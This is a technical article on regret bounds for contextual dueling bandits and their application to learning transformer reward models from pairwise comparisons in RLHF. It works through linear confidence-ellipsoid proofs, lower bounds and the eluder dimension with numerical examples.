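# Regret guarantees for dueling bandits with neural reward models

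## The setting: learning a reward from comparisons

In a dueling bandit problem, an online learning algorithm, called the learner, has to find good options by comparing them two at a time. In each round it receives a context, picks two options and observes only which one wins. Each option has a hidden reward, and the learner incurs a loss whenever it picks an option whose reward is below the best. A regret guarantee is a theorem that bounds the total loss. The standard theorems assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features that are known in advance. But the reward models that developers use to train language models are transformers, and training usually changes all of their weights.

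*The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues, 2009) introduced the problem with search engines in mind. The engine picks two of K ranking functions and mixes their results on one page, and the user's clicks reveal which ranking the user prefers. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) added a context, such as a description of the user, so that the best option could change from round to round. Dueling bandits are relevant to language models because of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model to those judgments and use its scores to train the language model. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) treated the prompt as the context of a bandit and the responses as its options. However,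 its comparisons came from a fixed collection, whereas a dueling bandit algorithm chooses which options to compare.

### One round

*Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the protocol in a general form. In round t, the learner receives a context xₜ and picks two options, aₜ and bₜ, from a finite set. It then receives one bit, which is 1 if aₜ won the comparison and 0 if bₜ did. For a language model, the context is a prompt, the options are candidate responses, and the bit comes from a person or another model that reads both responses and marks the better one.

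Something has to connect the bit to the hidden reward. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model, under which

P(a beats b | x) = σ(r⋆(x, a) − r⋆(x, b)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here r⋆ is the true reward function, and the sigmoid σ turns a reward gap into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 4 gives 98%. Whether human judgments follow this rule is an empirical question. Because the formula depends only on gaps, adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no probability. Comparisons can therefore identify differences in reward but not its absolute level, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

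The learner scores each candidate reward function by its log loss on the observed bits. If the candidate gives probability p to a win for aₜ, its loss is −log p when aₜ wins and −log(1 − p) otherwise. The candidate with the smallest total loss over all past rounds is the maximum-likelihood fit, which makes the observed bits most probable.

Suppose a prompt has three responses with true rewards 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1, and the learner compares the second with the third. The gap is 0.5, so the second response wins with probability 0.62. If it wins, a candidate with the correct gap incurs a loss of 0.47 (in natural logarithms), while a candidate that reverses the two responses, with a gap of −0.5, incurs 0.97. If the third response wins, the two losses are swapped. On average, the wrong candidate's loss is higher by about 0.12 per comparison, which is small next to the noise in a single outcome. Over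 a hundred such comparisons, the average difference adds up to about 12, against a random spread of about 5.

### What the learner loses

Fitting a reward function is only part of the job, because the pairs that the learner picks also cost something. Write a⋆ₜ for the best option in context xₜ. The two-arm regret of round t ("arm" is the older word for an option, from slot machines) is

Rₜ = 2r⋆(xₜ, a⋆ₜ) − r⋆(xₜ, aₜ) − r⋆(xₜ, bₜ),

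and the regret after T rounds is the sum of these. Many authors use half of it, the average regret, among them Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier (2022), in *Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models*, and Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Dueling Bandits*. Both groups also define a weak regret, which counts only the better option of the pair. For the prompt with rewards 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1 the choices look like this:

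| Pair picked | Chance that the better response wins | Two-arm regret | Average regret | Weak regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 1.0 | (no better one) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 and 0.6 | 60% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1.0 and 0.1 | 71% | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.6 and 0.1 | 62% | 1.3 | 0.65 | 0.4 |

The first row shows why exploration is difficult. Comparing the best response with itself incurs no regret but provides no new information. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) describes this as a full commitment, in which the learner stops gathering information. A learner that does not yet know which response is best has to incur regret on comparisons that might help identify it.

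Weak regret counts only the better of the two chosen options, since a user needs only one good answer. At least for linear rewards, this makes the problem no easier in the worst case. Bengs and colleagues proved that for every algorithm there is a problem with d features, and feature vectors of length at most 1, on which weak regret is at least of order √(dT). An earlier lower bound for average regret has the same order. Counting both options also helps in proofs. The gap between the two chosen options can never exceed their two-arm regret, as Zhang and colleagues observe, so a round with small regret is also a close comparison, and close comparisons carry more information about rewards than lopsided ones.

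Doubling an average-regret bound makes it comparable to a two-arm bound. A difference in units is easier to miss than this factor of two. Yue and colleagues measured regret by how far the best option's chance of beating each chosen option exceeds one half. For the pair in the last row of the table, that gives 0.10 + 0.21 = 0.31, while the two-arm regret in units of reward is 1.3.

Most of the theorems are meant to establish sublinear regret, which means that the regret divided by T goes to zero as T grows. If the bound is 20√T, the learner loses at most 2,000 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.2 per round, and at most 20,000 over a million rounds, or 0.02 per round. If every prompt had rewards like those in the table, any round in which the learner did not pick the best response twice would add at least 0.4 to the regret, so at most 50,000 of the million rounds could be of that kind. The share of such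 rounds shrinks towards zero, but the bound does not rule out that they keep occurring. It is therefore slightly weaker than the claim by Verma and colleagues that the learner will eventually find the best option and pick only that one. The bound also applies to the total loss over whatever prompts happened to arrive, not to any particular prompt.

### The candidates

Because a learner cannot search through every function from prompts and responses to numbers, it considers only a limited set of reward functions, called the reward class, whose values usually must lie between −B and B. Nearly every theorem about general reward classes assumes realizability, which means that the true reward function r⋆ belongs to the class. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, make the same assumption for ordinary bandits, where the learner picks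 one option and observes a numerical reward.

Realizability means different things in different papers. *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability* (Saha and Krishnamurthy, 2021) uses a class of functions that map each context to a table of preferences between all pairs of options, and assumes that the class contains the true function. These preferences need not come from a hidden reward, and may even be cyclic. A reader with a reward model should therefore check whether a theorem assumes that the class contains the true reward function or the true preference function.

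The bounds also depend on the size of the class. For a finite class, they depend on the logarithm of the number of functions. The proof has to rule out that any wrong candidate fits well by luck, and doing this for all candidates at once adds a term that grows only logarithmically with their number. For an infinite class, the count is replaced by the covering number, which is the smallest number of functions such that every member of the class lies within a distance ε of one of them. For example, if the reward is θ times a single feature, with θ between −B and B and the feature between −1 and 1, a grid of about B/ε values of θ is enough. With d features and d weights, the same idea takes very roughly (B/ε)^d functions, whose logarithm is d·log(B/ε). Zhang and colleagues cover the log losses of the candidates at distance 1/T and get d·log(1 + 8BT) for the linear class. With 4,096 features,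 B = 1 and T = 10,000 rounds, that is about 46,000.

### Known features and trained ones

In the linear class, every candidate reward has the form r(x, a) = ⟨w, φ(x, a)⟩, where φ maps a prompt and a response to d features and w holds d weights. The learner knows φ and has to find w. The reward gap between two responses is the inner product of w with the difference of their features, so fitting the comparisons is ordinary logistic regression.

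A transformer reward model looks very similar in formal terms. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard method, which reads a score from a decoder-only transformer at the final token of the response and trains the model by minimising the BTL log loss on a fixed dataset of comparisons.

A scalar output head computes the score from the last hidden state h as ⟨w, h(x, a)⟩ plus a constant that cancels in every comparison. Liu and colleagues give the length of h as 768 for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for Mistral 7B, and 12,288 for GPT-3. If φ = h, the two classes seem to coincide.

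They coincide only if h stays fixed, and in practice it rarely does. *CRISP* (2026), a paper on reward models for culturally appropriate behaviour, describes a typical case. It adds a randomly initialised linear head to Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and fully fine-tunes both the head and the transformer. Theorists have acknowledged this difference from the start. Zhu and colleagues mention in a footnote that reward learning for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, allowed further training of the features, whereas they hold φ fixed to simplify the analysis. Foster and Rakhlin also require φ to be fixed and known, though it may come from the penultimate layer of a pretrained network.

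Once h depends on trainable weights, the reward gap is no longer linear in the parameters the learner must estimate. Two candidate models can differ in their features as well as in their heads, and then no known d-dimensional vector describes how their predictions differ on a new prompt. The learner chooses its comparisons before it has the final features, so the finished model's linearity in those features does not help. The linear proof's confidence ellipsoid, a region of plausible weight vectors, therefore has no fixed space in which it can be defined.

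Even with realizability and a small class, regret can be high under optimism, a common strategy in which the learner picks the option with the highest reward that any still-plausible candidate assigns to it. Foster and Rakhlin give a counterexample with N contexts and two options. The good option always has reward 1/2 and the bad one 0. The class contains this true function and N rivals, each of which agrees with it except in one context of its own, where the good option has reward 0 and the bad one 1. Observations in other contexts cannot rule out the rival for a new context, so the optimistic learner tries the bad option every time a new context appears. With N = 1,000, its regret reaches 500, although the logarithm of the size of the class is only 6.9. (This learner observes noiseless numerical rewards, which are easier to learn from than comparisons.) In a linear class with few features,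 an observation in one context also constrains predictions in others, but a richer class can lack this property.

### Two questions for any extension

A sublinear regret bound for a richer reward class can still be too large to be useful. Two-arm regret never exceeds 4B per round, so a bound above 4BT over T rounds adds no information. For linear rewards with d features, Zhang and colleagues obtain a leading term of d√(BT), up to logarithms. With B = 1 and 4,096 features, this term drops below the trivial 4T only after about a million comparisons, and constants, logarithms and a further term in the bound raise the actual threshold. If d were instead the number of weights in a 7-billion-parameter model, the same calculation would give about 3 × 10¹⁸ comparisons.

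A direct covering argument also counts weights. *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (2026) collects matrix bounds in which the logarithm of the covering number grows with the number of entries, which is 16.8 million for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. If the matrix has rank at most 16, the corresponding count falls to about 131,000. These bounds are for covers of weights, and covering the reward functions also requires a limit on how fast the output changes with the weights. A useful extension needs a smaller measure of what the comparisons leave undetermined.

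The other question is whether the model meets the assumptions. Realizability is easier to satisfy with a trained transformer than with frozen features, which have to contain everything that people's preferences depend on, in a form that a single weighted sum can extract. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues requires rewards to lie within a known range, but the head in *CRISP* produces an unbounded score. The theorem also assumes that the learner finds the exact maximum-likelihood fit in every round and then chooses the next comparison itself, whereas the recipe in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* fits a dataset already collected by someone else.

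## The linear proof and where it uses linearity

For linear rewards, the regret proof has three steps. First, the likelihood fit gives an ellipsoid of weight vectors that contains the true one with high probability. Second, a rule for choosing pairs keeps each round's regret below a multiple of the learner's uncertainty about the pair it plays. Third, a determinant lemma limits how long those uncertainties can stay large. The version below mostly follows *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024). The theorem in that paper also covers an adversary who flips some of the answers, but here no answers are flipped.

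The difference between the features of the two options played in round t is zₜ = φ(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ, bₜ). Feature vectors have length at most 1 and the true weight vector w⋆ has length at most B, so zₜ has length at most 2 and the true reward gap zₜ·w⋆ lies between −2B and 2B.

### From the fit to an ellipsoid

Saha and Gopalan (2020), in *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*, observed that each comparison is a noisy logistic measurement of w⋆ in the direction zₜ. Estimation results for ordinary bandits with a logistic reward therefore carry over. Let oₛ be the bit from round s and εₛ = oₛ − σ(zₛ·w⋆) its noise, which averages zero. The learner takes the weights ŵₜ that minimise the total log loss plus a small penalty, (2/κ)‖w‖². Setting the derivative to zero and subtracting the same expression at w⋆ gives

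Hₜ(ŵₜ − w⋆) = Σ εₛzₛ − (4/κ)w⋆, with Hₜ = (4/κ)I + Σ σ′ₛ zₛzₛᵀ.

The sums run over past rounds, and σ′ₛ is the average slope of the sigmoid between the predicted gap and the true one. The inverse curvature κ is the largest value of 1/σ′ over possible gaps, so every slope is at least 1/κ. Hence Hₜ is at least Vₜ/κ, where

Vₜ = 4I + Σ zₛzₛᵀ.

This matrix records which directions the learner has compared, and how often. (The bound on the slopes also requires the fitted weights to stay in the region for which κ was computed. Saha and Gopalan compute it over weights within distance 1 of the truth, and start with a stretch of random comparisons so that the data cover every direction.)

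What remains is the noise term Σ εₛzₛ. Ordinary concentration bounds do not apply directly, because the learner picks each pair in the light of earlier outcomes. A self-normalised bound, which measures the sum against Vₜ itself, handles this dependence. With probability at least 1 − δ, in every round up to T,

(ŵₜ − w⋆)ᵀ Vₜ (ŵₜ − w⋆) ≤ β², with β = 2B + (κ/2)·√(d log(1 + T/d) + 2 log(1/δ)).

The weight vectors that satisfy this inequality form an ellipsoid around ŵₜ, which is narrower in directions the learner has compared more often. Its radius β grows like κ√(d log T). For the sigmoid, κ = 2 + e^(2B) + e^(−2B), which is about 9.5 for B = 1 and 405 for B = 3. Many papers, including the two above, use κ for the smallest slope, so their bounds have 1/κ where this one has κ.

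### Charging the regret to the pair played

The width of a feature difference u is sₜ(u) = √(uᵀVₜ⁻¹u). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the fitted gap u·ŵₜ is within β·sₜ(u) of the true gap u·w⋆. The learner can therefore bound the error of the fitted gap for any pair, including pairs it has not played.

The regret, however, compares the chosen options with the best option a⋆, which the learner may not have played. Only the played pair adds to Vₜ, so the width of some other pair could stay large indefinitely. The selection rule must therefore choose a pair whose width is large enough to bound the regret.

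Saha and Gopalan's first algorithm, MaxInP (later papers usually cite a 2021 paper by Saha for it), draws both options from a set of plausible winners. An option stays in this set if no other option beats it in the fit by more than the error bar, which is β times the width of the pair. When the ellipsoid contains w⋆, the best option a⋆ is always in the set. The learner plays the widest pair in the set. Since a⋆ beats aₜ by at most one error bar in the fit, its true lead is at most two error bars, or 2β times the width of the pair (a⋆, aₜ). Both of these options are in the set, so the played pair is at least as wide, and the lead is at most 2β·sₜ(zₜ). The same bound holds for bₜ, so the two-arm regret is at most 4β·sₜ(zₜ).

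CoLSTIM, an algorithm by Bengs and colleagues, selects the two options differently. It adds random perturbations to the estimated rewards and picks the option with the highest perturbed estimate as the first. The second is the option with the highest optimistic estimate of its lead over the first. The guarantee still holds when the perturbations are arbitrarily small, in which case the first choice is essentially greedy and exploration comes from the second.

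In the greedy limit, let G ≥ 0 be the estimated lead of aₜ over bₜ. The best option was also available as a challenger, so its true lead over aₜ is at most β·sₜ(zₜ) − G. The true lead of aₜ over bₜ is at most β·sₜ(zₜ) + G. The two-arm regret is the second lead plus twice the first, so it is at most 3β·sₜ(zₜ) − G, and therefore at most 3β·sₜ(zₜ).

Di and colleagues choose both options at once, by maximising the sum of the options' estimated rewards plus β times the width of the pair. Comparing the chosen pair with (a⋆, aₜ) and with (a⋆, bₜ), and adding the two inequalities, gives a bound of 2β·sₜ(zₜ).

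Posterior sampling has no width in its selection rule. Li, Zhao and Gu (2024), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits*, draw two weight vectors independently, and each selects its favourite option. If w₁ selected aₜ, the regret of aₜ is exactly

(w₁ − w⋆)·zₜ − [w₁·zₜ − w⋆·(φ(xₜ, a⋆ₜ) − φ(xₜ, bₜ))].

The first part is the error of w₁ on the pair played. The bracket is how much w₁ overestimates the best available lead over bₜ. If w₁ is optimistic, the bracket is positive and the regret is at most the error on the played pair. An extra "Feel-Good" term in the posterior favours optimistic weights. Because the draws are independent, a decoupling argument can relate the remaining error to how well the weights fit past data.

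| Selection rule | How it explores | Bound on a round's two-arm regret |
|---|---|---|
| Widest pair of plausible winners (Saha and Gopalan) | Both options | 4β × width |
| Greedy option and optimistic challenger (Bengs and colleagues, greedy limit) | Second option | 3β × width |
| Highest joint score (Di and colleagues) | Both options | 2β × width |
| Two posterior samples (Li and colleagues) | Randomness and optimism in the samples | Only in expectation, without a width |

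### The elliptical potential lemma

The lemma concerns any sequence of vectors z₁, …, z_T in d dimensions with length at most 2, however the learner chose them. With Vₜ as above,

Σ sₜ(zₜ)² ≤ 2 log(det V_(T+1) / det V₁) ≤ 2d log(1 + T/d).

For the proof, note that adding zₜzₜᵀ to Vₜ multiplies its determinant by exactly 1 + sₜ(zₜ)². A wide pair therefore makes the determinant jump, and a narrow one barely changes it. Multiplying over all rounds and taking logarithms gives

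log(det V_(T+1) / det V₁) = Σ log(1 + sₜ(zₜ)²).

Because V₁ = 4I and zₜ has length at most 2, every squared width is at most 1. The first inequality then follows from y ≤ 2 log(1 + y), which holds for y between 0 and 1. For the second, the d eigenvalues of V_(T+1) sum to at most 4d + 4T. Their product, the determinant, is largest when they are all equal, so det V_(T+1) is at most (4 + 4T/d)^d, while det V₁ = 4^d.

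The regret depends on widths rather than squared widths, and another use of Cauchy–Schwarz converts one into the other:

Σ sₜ(zₜ) ≤ √(T · Σ sₜ(zₜ)²) ≤ √(2dT log(1 + T/d)).

Multiplying by 2β, for the joint rule of Di and colleagues, bounds the total two-arm regret with probability at least 1 − δ:

Regret ≤ 2β·√(2dT log(1 + T/d)), which is of order κ·d√T·log T.

One factor of √d comes from the radius of the ellipsoid and the other from the sum of the widths. The κ comes entirely from the radius. Li and colleagues' bound for posterior sampling has e^B, roughly √κ, in place of κ, but it holds for the expected regret.

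The constants in this bound are large. With 4,096 features and B = 1, the bound falls below the trivial 4T only after about 5 × 10¹⁰ comparisons, whereas the leading term d√(BT) alone would do so after about a million.

The rules have similar bounds but perform differently in simulations. With 10 features and 50 options, Saha and Gopalan found that MaxInP clearly beat earlier dueling bandit methods. In a similar setup, Bengs and colleagues found it only slightly better than picking pairs at random and well behind CoLSTIM. Part of this difference may come from MaxInP's parameters, which Bengs and colleagues had to choose themselves. Li and colleagues ran simulations with up to 15 features and 32 options, and posterior sampling had the lowest regret even after they tuned the competing methods over four values. Posterior sampling also did well without the Feel-Good term, which their theorem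 relies on. All these simulations used far fewer features than a language model has.

### Four comparisons in two dimensions

Suppose a prompt has four responses, numbered 1 to 4, with features (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Before any comparison, V = 4I and its determinant is 16. The feature difference for the pair 1–3 is (1, −1), so its squared width starts at 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5. The table follows this pair through four comparisons picked by hand for illustration.

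| Pair played | V before | Squared width of the played pair | det V after | Squared width of 1–3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | diag(4, 4) | 1 | 32 | 0.375 |
| 1 and 2 | diag(8, 4) | 0.5 | 48 | 0.333 |
| 3 and 4 | diag(12, 4) | 1 | 96 | 0.208 |
| 1 and 3 | diag(12, 8) | 0.208 | 116 | 0.172 |

The first three comparisons reduce the uncertainty about 1 and 3 without playing them against each other. Repeating the first comparison helps less each time. It measures only the first feature, so repeating it alone could never bring the squared width of 1–3 below 0.25. Comparing 3 with 4 measures the other feature and helps more. After the last comparison, the matrix has 13 and 9 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere.

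Each determinant is the previous one times (1 + the squared width of the played pair), so the first two steps give 16 × 2 = 32 and 32 × 1.5 = 48. The squared widths sum to 2.71, below the lemma's bound of 2 log(116/16) = 3.96. The table does not include the answers because V depends only on which pairs the learner played.

A small width does not by itself make an estimate useful. After these four comparisons, with B = 1 and 95% confidence, the radius β is about 16. The error bar for the pair 1–3 is therefore 0.415β, or about 6.5, which is much larger than the true gap between the two responses, since that gap cannot exceed 1.41.

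### The matching lower bound

Li and colleagues proved that no algorithm can improve on the order d√T in general. For the sigmoid and T at least of order d²/B², every algorithm has some w⋆ on which its expected regret is at least a constant times d√T. In their construction, every vector of length at most 1 is an option.

The proof gives each coordinate of w⋆ a size of about √(d/T) and an unknown sign. Each option has squared length at most one, so over T rounds the squared entries in each coordinate sum to about T/d, averaged across the d coordinates. Multiplying this sum by the squared weight d/T gives a constant amount of information about each sign, which is too little to identify it reliably. The learner therefore loses a constant fraction of the best option's reward in each round. That reward is ‖w⋆‖, or about d/√T, so the total loss over T rounds is of order d√T.

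For vectors of length at most 1, Bengs and colleagues prove a lower bound of √(dT), which is weaker than d√T. They prove a d√T bound only for features in a cube with entries between −1 and 1, where vectors can be as long as √d. Saha and Gopalan prove a √(dT) lower bound for a finite number K of options per round, and their second algorithm, Sta'D, achieves √(dT log K) up to further logarithms. These results are consistent with the stronger lower bound because approximating every direction in d dimensions takes about 2^d options, and when K = 2^d, √(dT log K) matches d√T up to a constant factor.

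The finite case is relevant to language models because a learner typically chooses among a few sampled responses. With 16 responses and 4,096 features, √(d log K) is about 107, roughly 38 times smaller than d. Sta'D achieves this reduction by sorting rounds into stages so that the outcomes used for each estimate are independent. It then needs to bound the error only for the available pairs, which avoids the factor of √d that comes from bounding it in all directions at once. However, its theorem requires an initial phase in which the number of random comparisons is at least proportional to κ⁴d², which is already about 1.4 × 10¹¹ with 4,096 features and B = 1.

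The abstract of Bengs and colleagues gives √(dT) for CoLSTIM, but their main theorem gives d√T log T. The √(dT) rate requires the smallest eigenvalue of the comparison matrix to grow in proportion to T. For a fixed nonzero w⋆, that growth would force linear regret, because the sum of the squared gaps (zₜ·w⋆)² is at least the smallest eigenvalue times ‖w⋆‖² and at most 2B times the two-arm regret. Their stagewise variant does not need this condition and achieves √(dT log K), up to logarithmic factors.

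Di and colleagues showed that a factor of κ is unavoidable for some functions, other than the sigmoid, that link gaps to probabilities. These functions have a slope of only 1/κ even near a tie, whereas the sigmoid's slope there is 1/4 for any B. A second algorithm in the same paper removes κ from the leading term of its regret bound.

### What each step takes from linearity

The ellipsoid requires the reward gap to be linear in a finite weight vector. Linearity gives every error in a predicted gap the form zₛ·(ŵₜ − w⋆), with the same unknown vector in every round, so the errors combine into a single matrix Hₜ. A fine-tuned transformer's reward gap is not linear in its weights. Two distant weight vectors can even define the same reward function, and then no amount of data would shrink an ellipsoid around either.

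Bounding regret by the played pair's uncertainty requires only a set of plausible rewards that contains the true one and an error bar that is valid for every pair. In the linear case, the error bar has the closed form β·sₜ(u), which the learner can compute from known features before playing the pair. For a general class, it is the most that any two plausible reward functions disagree about the pair, and finding it requires a search over functions. Zhang and colleagues take this approach with a greedy option and an optimistic challenger, although they had to change the challenger's score for the regret calculation to work.

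The potential lemma requires the determinant to grow slowly, which requires fixed features. The identity behind the lemma compares Vₜ with Vₜ + zₜzₜᵀ and requires all earlier terms to stay unchanged. If training changes a transformer's last hidden state between rounds, every earlier zₛ changes too, and the product of the determinant ratios no longer telescopes.

Fixed features alone are easy to obtain, because any finite class of N reward functions is linear in N fixed features. The features are the values of the N functions, and the weight vector selects one of them. But the lemma then applies with d = N, whereas a good bound for a finite class would depend on log N. In Foster and Rakhlin's example with 1,000 contexts, d is about a thousand, which is large enough for the optimistic learner to mispredict the reward once in every context.

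## Replacing the ellipsoid with a set of functions: the eluder dimension

The linear proof describes uncertainty with an ellipsoid of weight vectors and bounds it with a determinant. Both require fixed features, so a richer reward class needs substitutes. In *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, Russo and Van Roy (2013) used a confidence set of functions instead of weight vectors, and the eluder dimension where the potential lemma used d. They studied ordinary bandits, but most of the argument also applies to comparisons.

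### The definition

Take a class F of functions on a set of queries. In an ordinary bandit, a query is an option in its context. In a dueling bandit, it is a pair of options. A query q is ε-independent of earlier queries q₁, …, qₙ if F contains two functions f and g that nearly agree on the earlier queries,

√(Σ (f(qᵢ) − g(qᵢ))²) ≤ ε,

but differ by more than ε at q. In that case, a learner who knows the earlier answers to within ε could still be surprised by the answer to q. If no such pair of functions exists, q is ε-dependent on the earlier queries.

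The eluder dimension dim(F, ε) is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some ε′ ≥ ε, every query is ε′-independent of the ones before it. Allowing a larger ε′ ensures that the dimension never falls as ε shrinks. Some papers require a difference of at least ε instead of more than ε, which can change the count slightly. Foster and Rakhlin use a variant in which one of the two functions being compared is always the true one. This variant can be smaller because disagreements between two wrong candidates don't count.

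For linear functions in the plane, let the queries q be vectors of length at most 1 and the functions be f(q) = w·q, with w also of length at most 1. Two candidates then differ by v·q, where v has length at most 2. After the queries (1, 0) and (0, 1), any two candidates that agree to within ε have |v| ≤ ε, so no further query can be a surprise and the sequence ends at length two.

Starting with short vectors gives a longer sequence. With ε = 0.1, the query (0.051, 0) can come first and count as independent, since two candidates can differ on it by 0.102. A later query along the same axis is independent if its squared length exceeds the sum of the earlier squared lengths. The squared lengths can therefore start at about 0.0026 and roughly double from the third query on, which allows ten queries before the squared length passes 1. Another ten fit on the other axis, so the eluder dimension is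 at least 20. Halving ε adds about two queries per axis. In d dimensions the eluder dimension is of order d·log(1/ε), and an explicit bound in *A Free Lunch from the Noise* (2021) gives 68 for this example.

Suppose a prompt has n responses and each candidate reward function favours one of them, so that candidate i gives reward 1 to response i and 0 to all others. After queries on responses 1 to k − 1, candidates k and n agree on every response queried, but they differ by 1 on response k. This holds for every k up to n − 1, after which the rewards of the first n − 1 responses determine the reward of the last. The eluder dimension is therefore exactly n − 1 for any ε below 1. With 1,000 responses it is 999, while the natural logarithm of the number of candidates is only 6.9.

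Foster and Rakhlin's example with N contexts has a large eluder dimension for the same reason. Russo and Van Roy extend the favourite-response class to a continuum of options between 0 and 1, with a single rewarded point drawn uniformly. No algorithm can find that point, so the expected regret after T rounds is T.

### A confidence set defined by loss

Let f̂ₜ be the function in F with the smallest total squared loss on the observations before round t. Russo and Van Roy first consider one fixed candidate f. With probability at least 1 − δ, in every round,

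loss(f) ≥ loss(f⋆) + ½ Σ (f(qₛ) − f⋆(qₛ))² − 4v log(1/δ),

where f⋆ is the true function and v measures the size of the noise (1/4 is enough for a single bit). A wrong candidate can thus fit better than the truth by luck, but only if its predictions on past queries are close to the true ones.

For a class of N functions, replacing δ by δ/N makes the inequality hold for all of them at once. The fitted function has a loss no larger than that of f⋆, so

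Σ (f̂ₜ(qₛ) − f⋆(qₛ))² ≤ β², with β² = 8v log(N/δ).

The confidence set Fₜ consists of all functions in F whose squared distance from f̂ₜ on past queries is at most β². It contains f⋆ in every round with probability at least 1 − δ. For an infinite class, N becomes the covering number, and β² gains a small term for approximation error. The argument doesn't use features or weights, but it does need realizability, because f̂ₜ is only guaranteed to fit the data at least as well as f⋆ if f⋆ is in F.

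### Counting the wide rounds

The width wₜ(q) is the most that two functions in Fₜ disagree about q. For any ε, the number of rounds in which the learner plays a query with width above ε is at most

(4β²/ε² + 1) · dim(F, ε).

The proof bounds how many disjoint groups of past queries a wide query can depend on. If the query in round t has width above ε, two functions f and g in Fₜ differ on it by more than ε. Both lie within β of f̂ₜ on past queries, so the squared differences between f and g there sum to at most 4β². Suppose the new query is ε-dependent on each of K disjoint groups of past queries. Then these squared differences must sum to more than ε² in each group, since otherwise f and g would differ by at most ε on the new query. Summing over the groups gives Kε² < 4β², so K < 4β²/ε².

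It remains to show that a long list of wide queries would contain one that depends on many groups. Suppose we have K empty bins and go through the wide queries in order, placing each in a bin whose contents it is ε-independent of. Each bin then holds an ε-independent sequence, so it contains at most dim(F, ε) queries. After at most K·dim(F, ε) placements, the next query would therefore be ε-dependent on the contents of all K bins. If K is the smallest integer that is at least 4β²/ε², such a query would contradict the previous paragraph, so the list contains at most K·dim(F, ε) wide queries.

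The dimension limits the number of separate unknowns the learner can face, and 4β²/ε² is roughly how many times it must revisit each one to average out the noise. In the example with 1,000 responses, noise of size v = 1/4 and 95% confidence, β² is 19.8. At ε = 0.5, the bound allows about 318 wide rounds per unit of dimension, or about 318,000 in total.

To add up the widths, write D for dim(F, 1/T) and sort the rounds from widest to narrowest. If the k-th width w exceeds 1/T, the counting bound gives k ≤ (4β²/w² + 1)D. For k > D this means

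w ≤ 2β√(D/(k − D)).

The first D rounds contribute at most D times the largest possible width, which is written C here. Rounds with width below 1/T contribute at most 1 altogether. Since the sum of 1/√j for j up to T is at most 2√T,

Σ wₜ(qₜ) ≤ 1 + CD + 4β√(DT).

With β² of order log N, the leading term is √(D · log N · T).

### From widths to two-arm regret

In a dueling bandit, let each f be a reward gap, f(x, a, b) = r(x, a) − r(x, b). Each observation is a bit with mean σ(f⋆), so the loss argument bounds the error in win probability. The slope of the sigmoid is at least 1/κ on the relevant range, so the error in the gap is at most κ times the error in probability. Therefore β is κ√(2 log(N/δ)) in units of reward.

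The rule that plays the widest pair of plausible winners needs no other change. With the width wₜ as its error bar, the same argument as in the linear proof bounds each round's two-arm regret by 4wₜ. Reward gaps lie between −2B and 2B, so C = 4B and

Regret ≤ 4 + 16BD + 16β√(DT), which is of order κ√(D · log N · T).

For linear rewards, D and log N are both of order d·log T, so the bound becomes κ·d√T·log T, the same order as the elliptical potential lemma gives. But the constants are much worse. With 4,096 features and B = 1, the bound from the linear proof falls below the trivial bound after about 5 × 10¹⁰ comparisons. The bound from the general proof, with the explicit dimension bound from *A Free Lunch from the Noise*, does so after about 6 × 10¹⁴.

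Posterior sampling doesn't construct a confidence set or compute widths, but Russo and Van Roy show that its regret, averaged over its prior, has a bound in terms of the same widths.

### What comparisons change

Comparisons provide information only about reward gaps, so the relevant class is the set of gap functions, whose eluder dimension can differ from that of the rewards. For the favourite-response class, using gaps does not reduce the dimension much. Comparing responses 1, 2, 3 and so on with response n still gives n − 2 independent queries, and no independent sequence of pairs is longer than 2n.

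Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, handle the missing level differently. They compare every new response with one fixed reference response, and enlarge the reward class by adding an unknown constant to each function. For linear rewards, the constant acts as one more feature, so d becomes d + 1. For a general class with rewards between 0 and H, they prove that the enlarged class has dimension at most

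(216H/ε) · dim(R, ε/2)^1.5.

The proof divides the possible constants into narrow bands, so the constant is almost fixed within each one, and keeps the band that contains the most queries.

The factor 1/ε matters because ε shrinks with T in the regret proof. With ε = 1/T, the dimension bound would grow in proportion to T, and the regret bound would be linear in T. Wang and colleagues use ε = 1/√T, which gives regret of order T^(3/4) in the worst case, provided the original dimension grows only logarithmically. A dimension bound for rewards should therefore not be used directly in a theorem about gaps. Bounding the dimension of the gap class itself may give a better rate.

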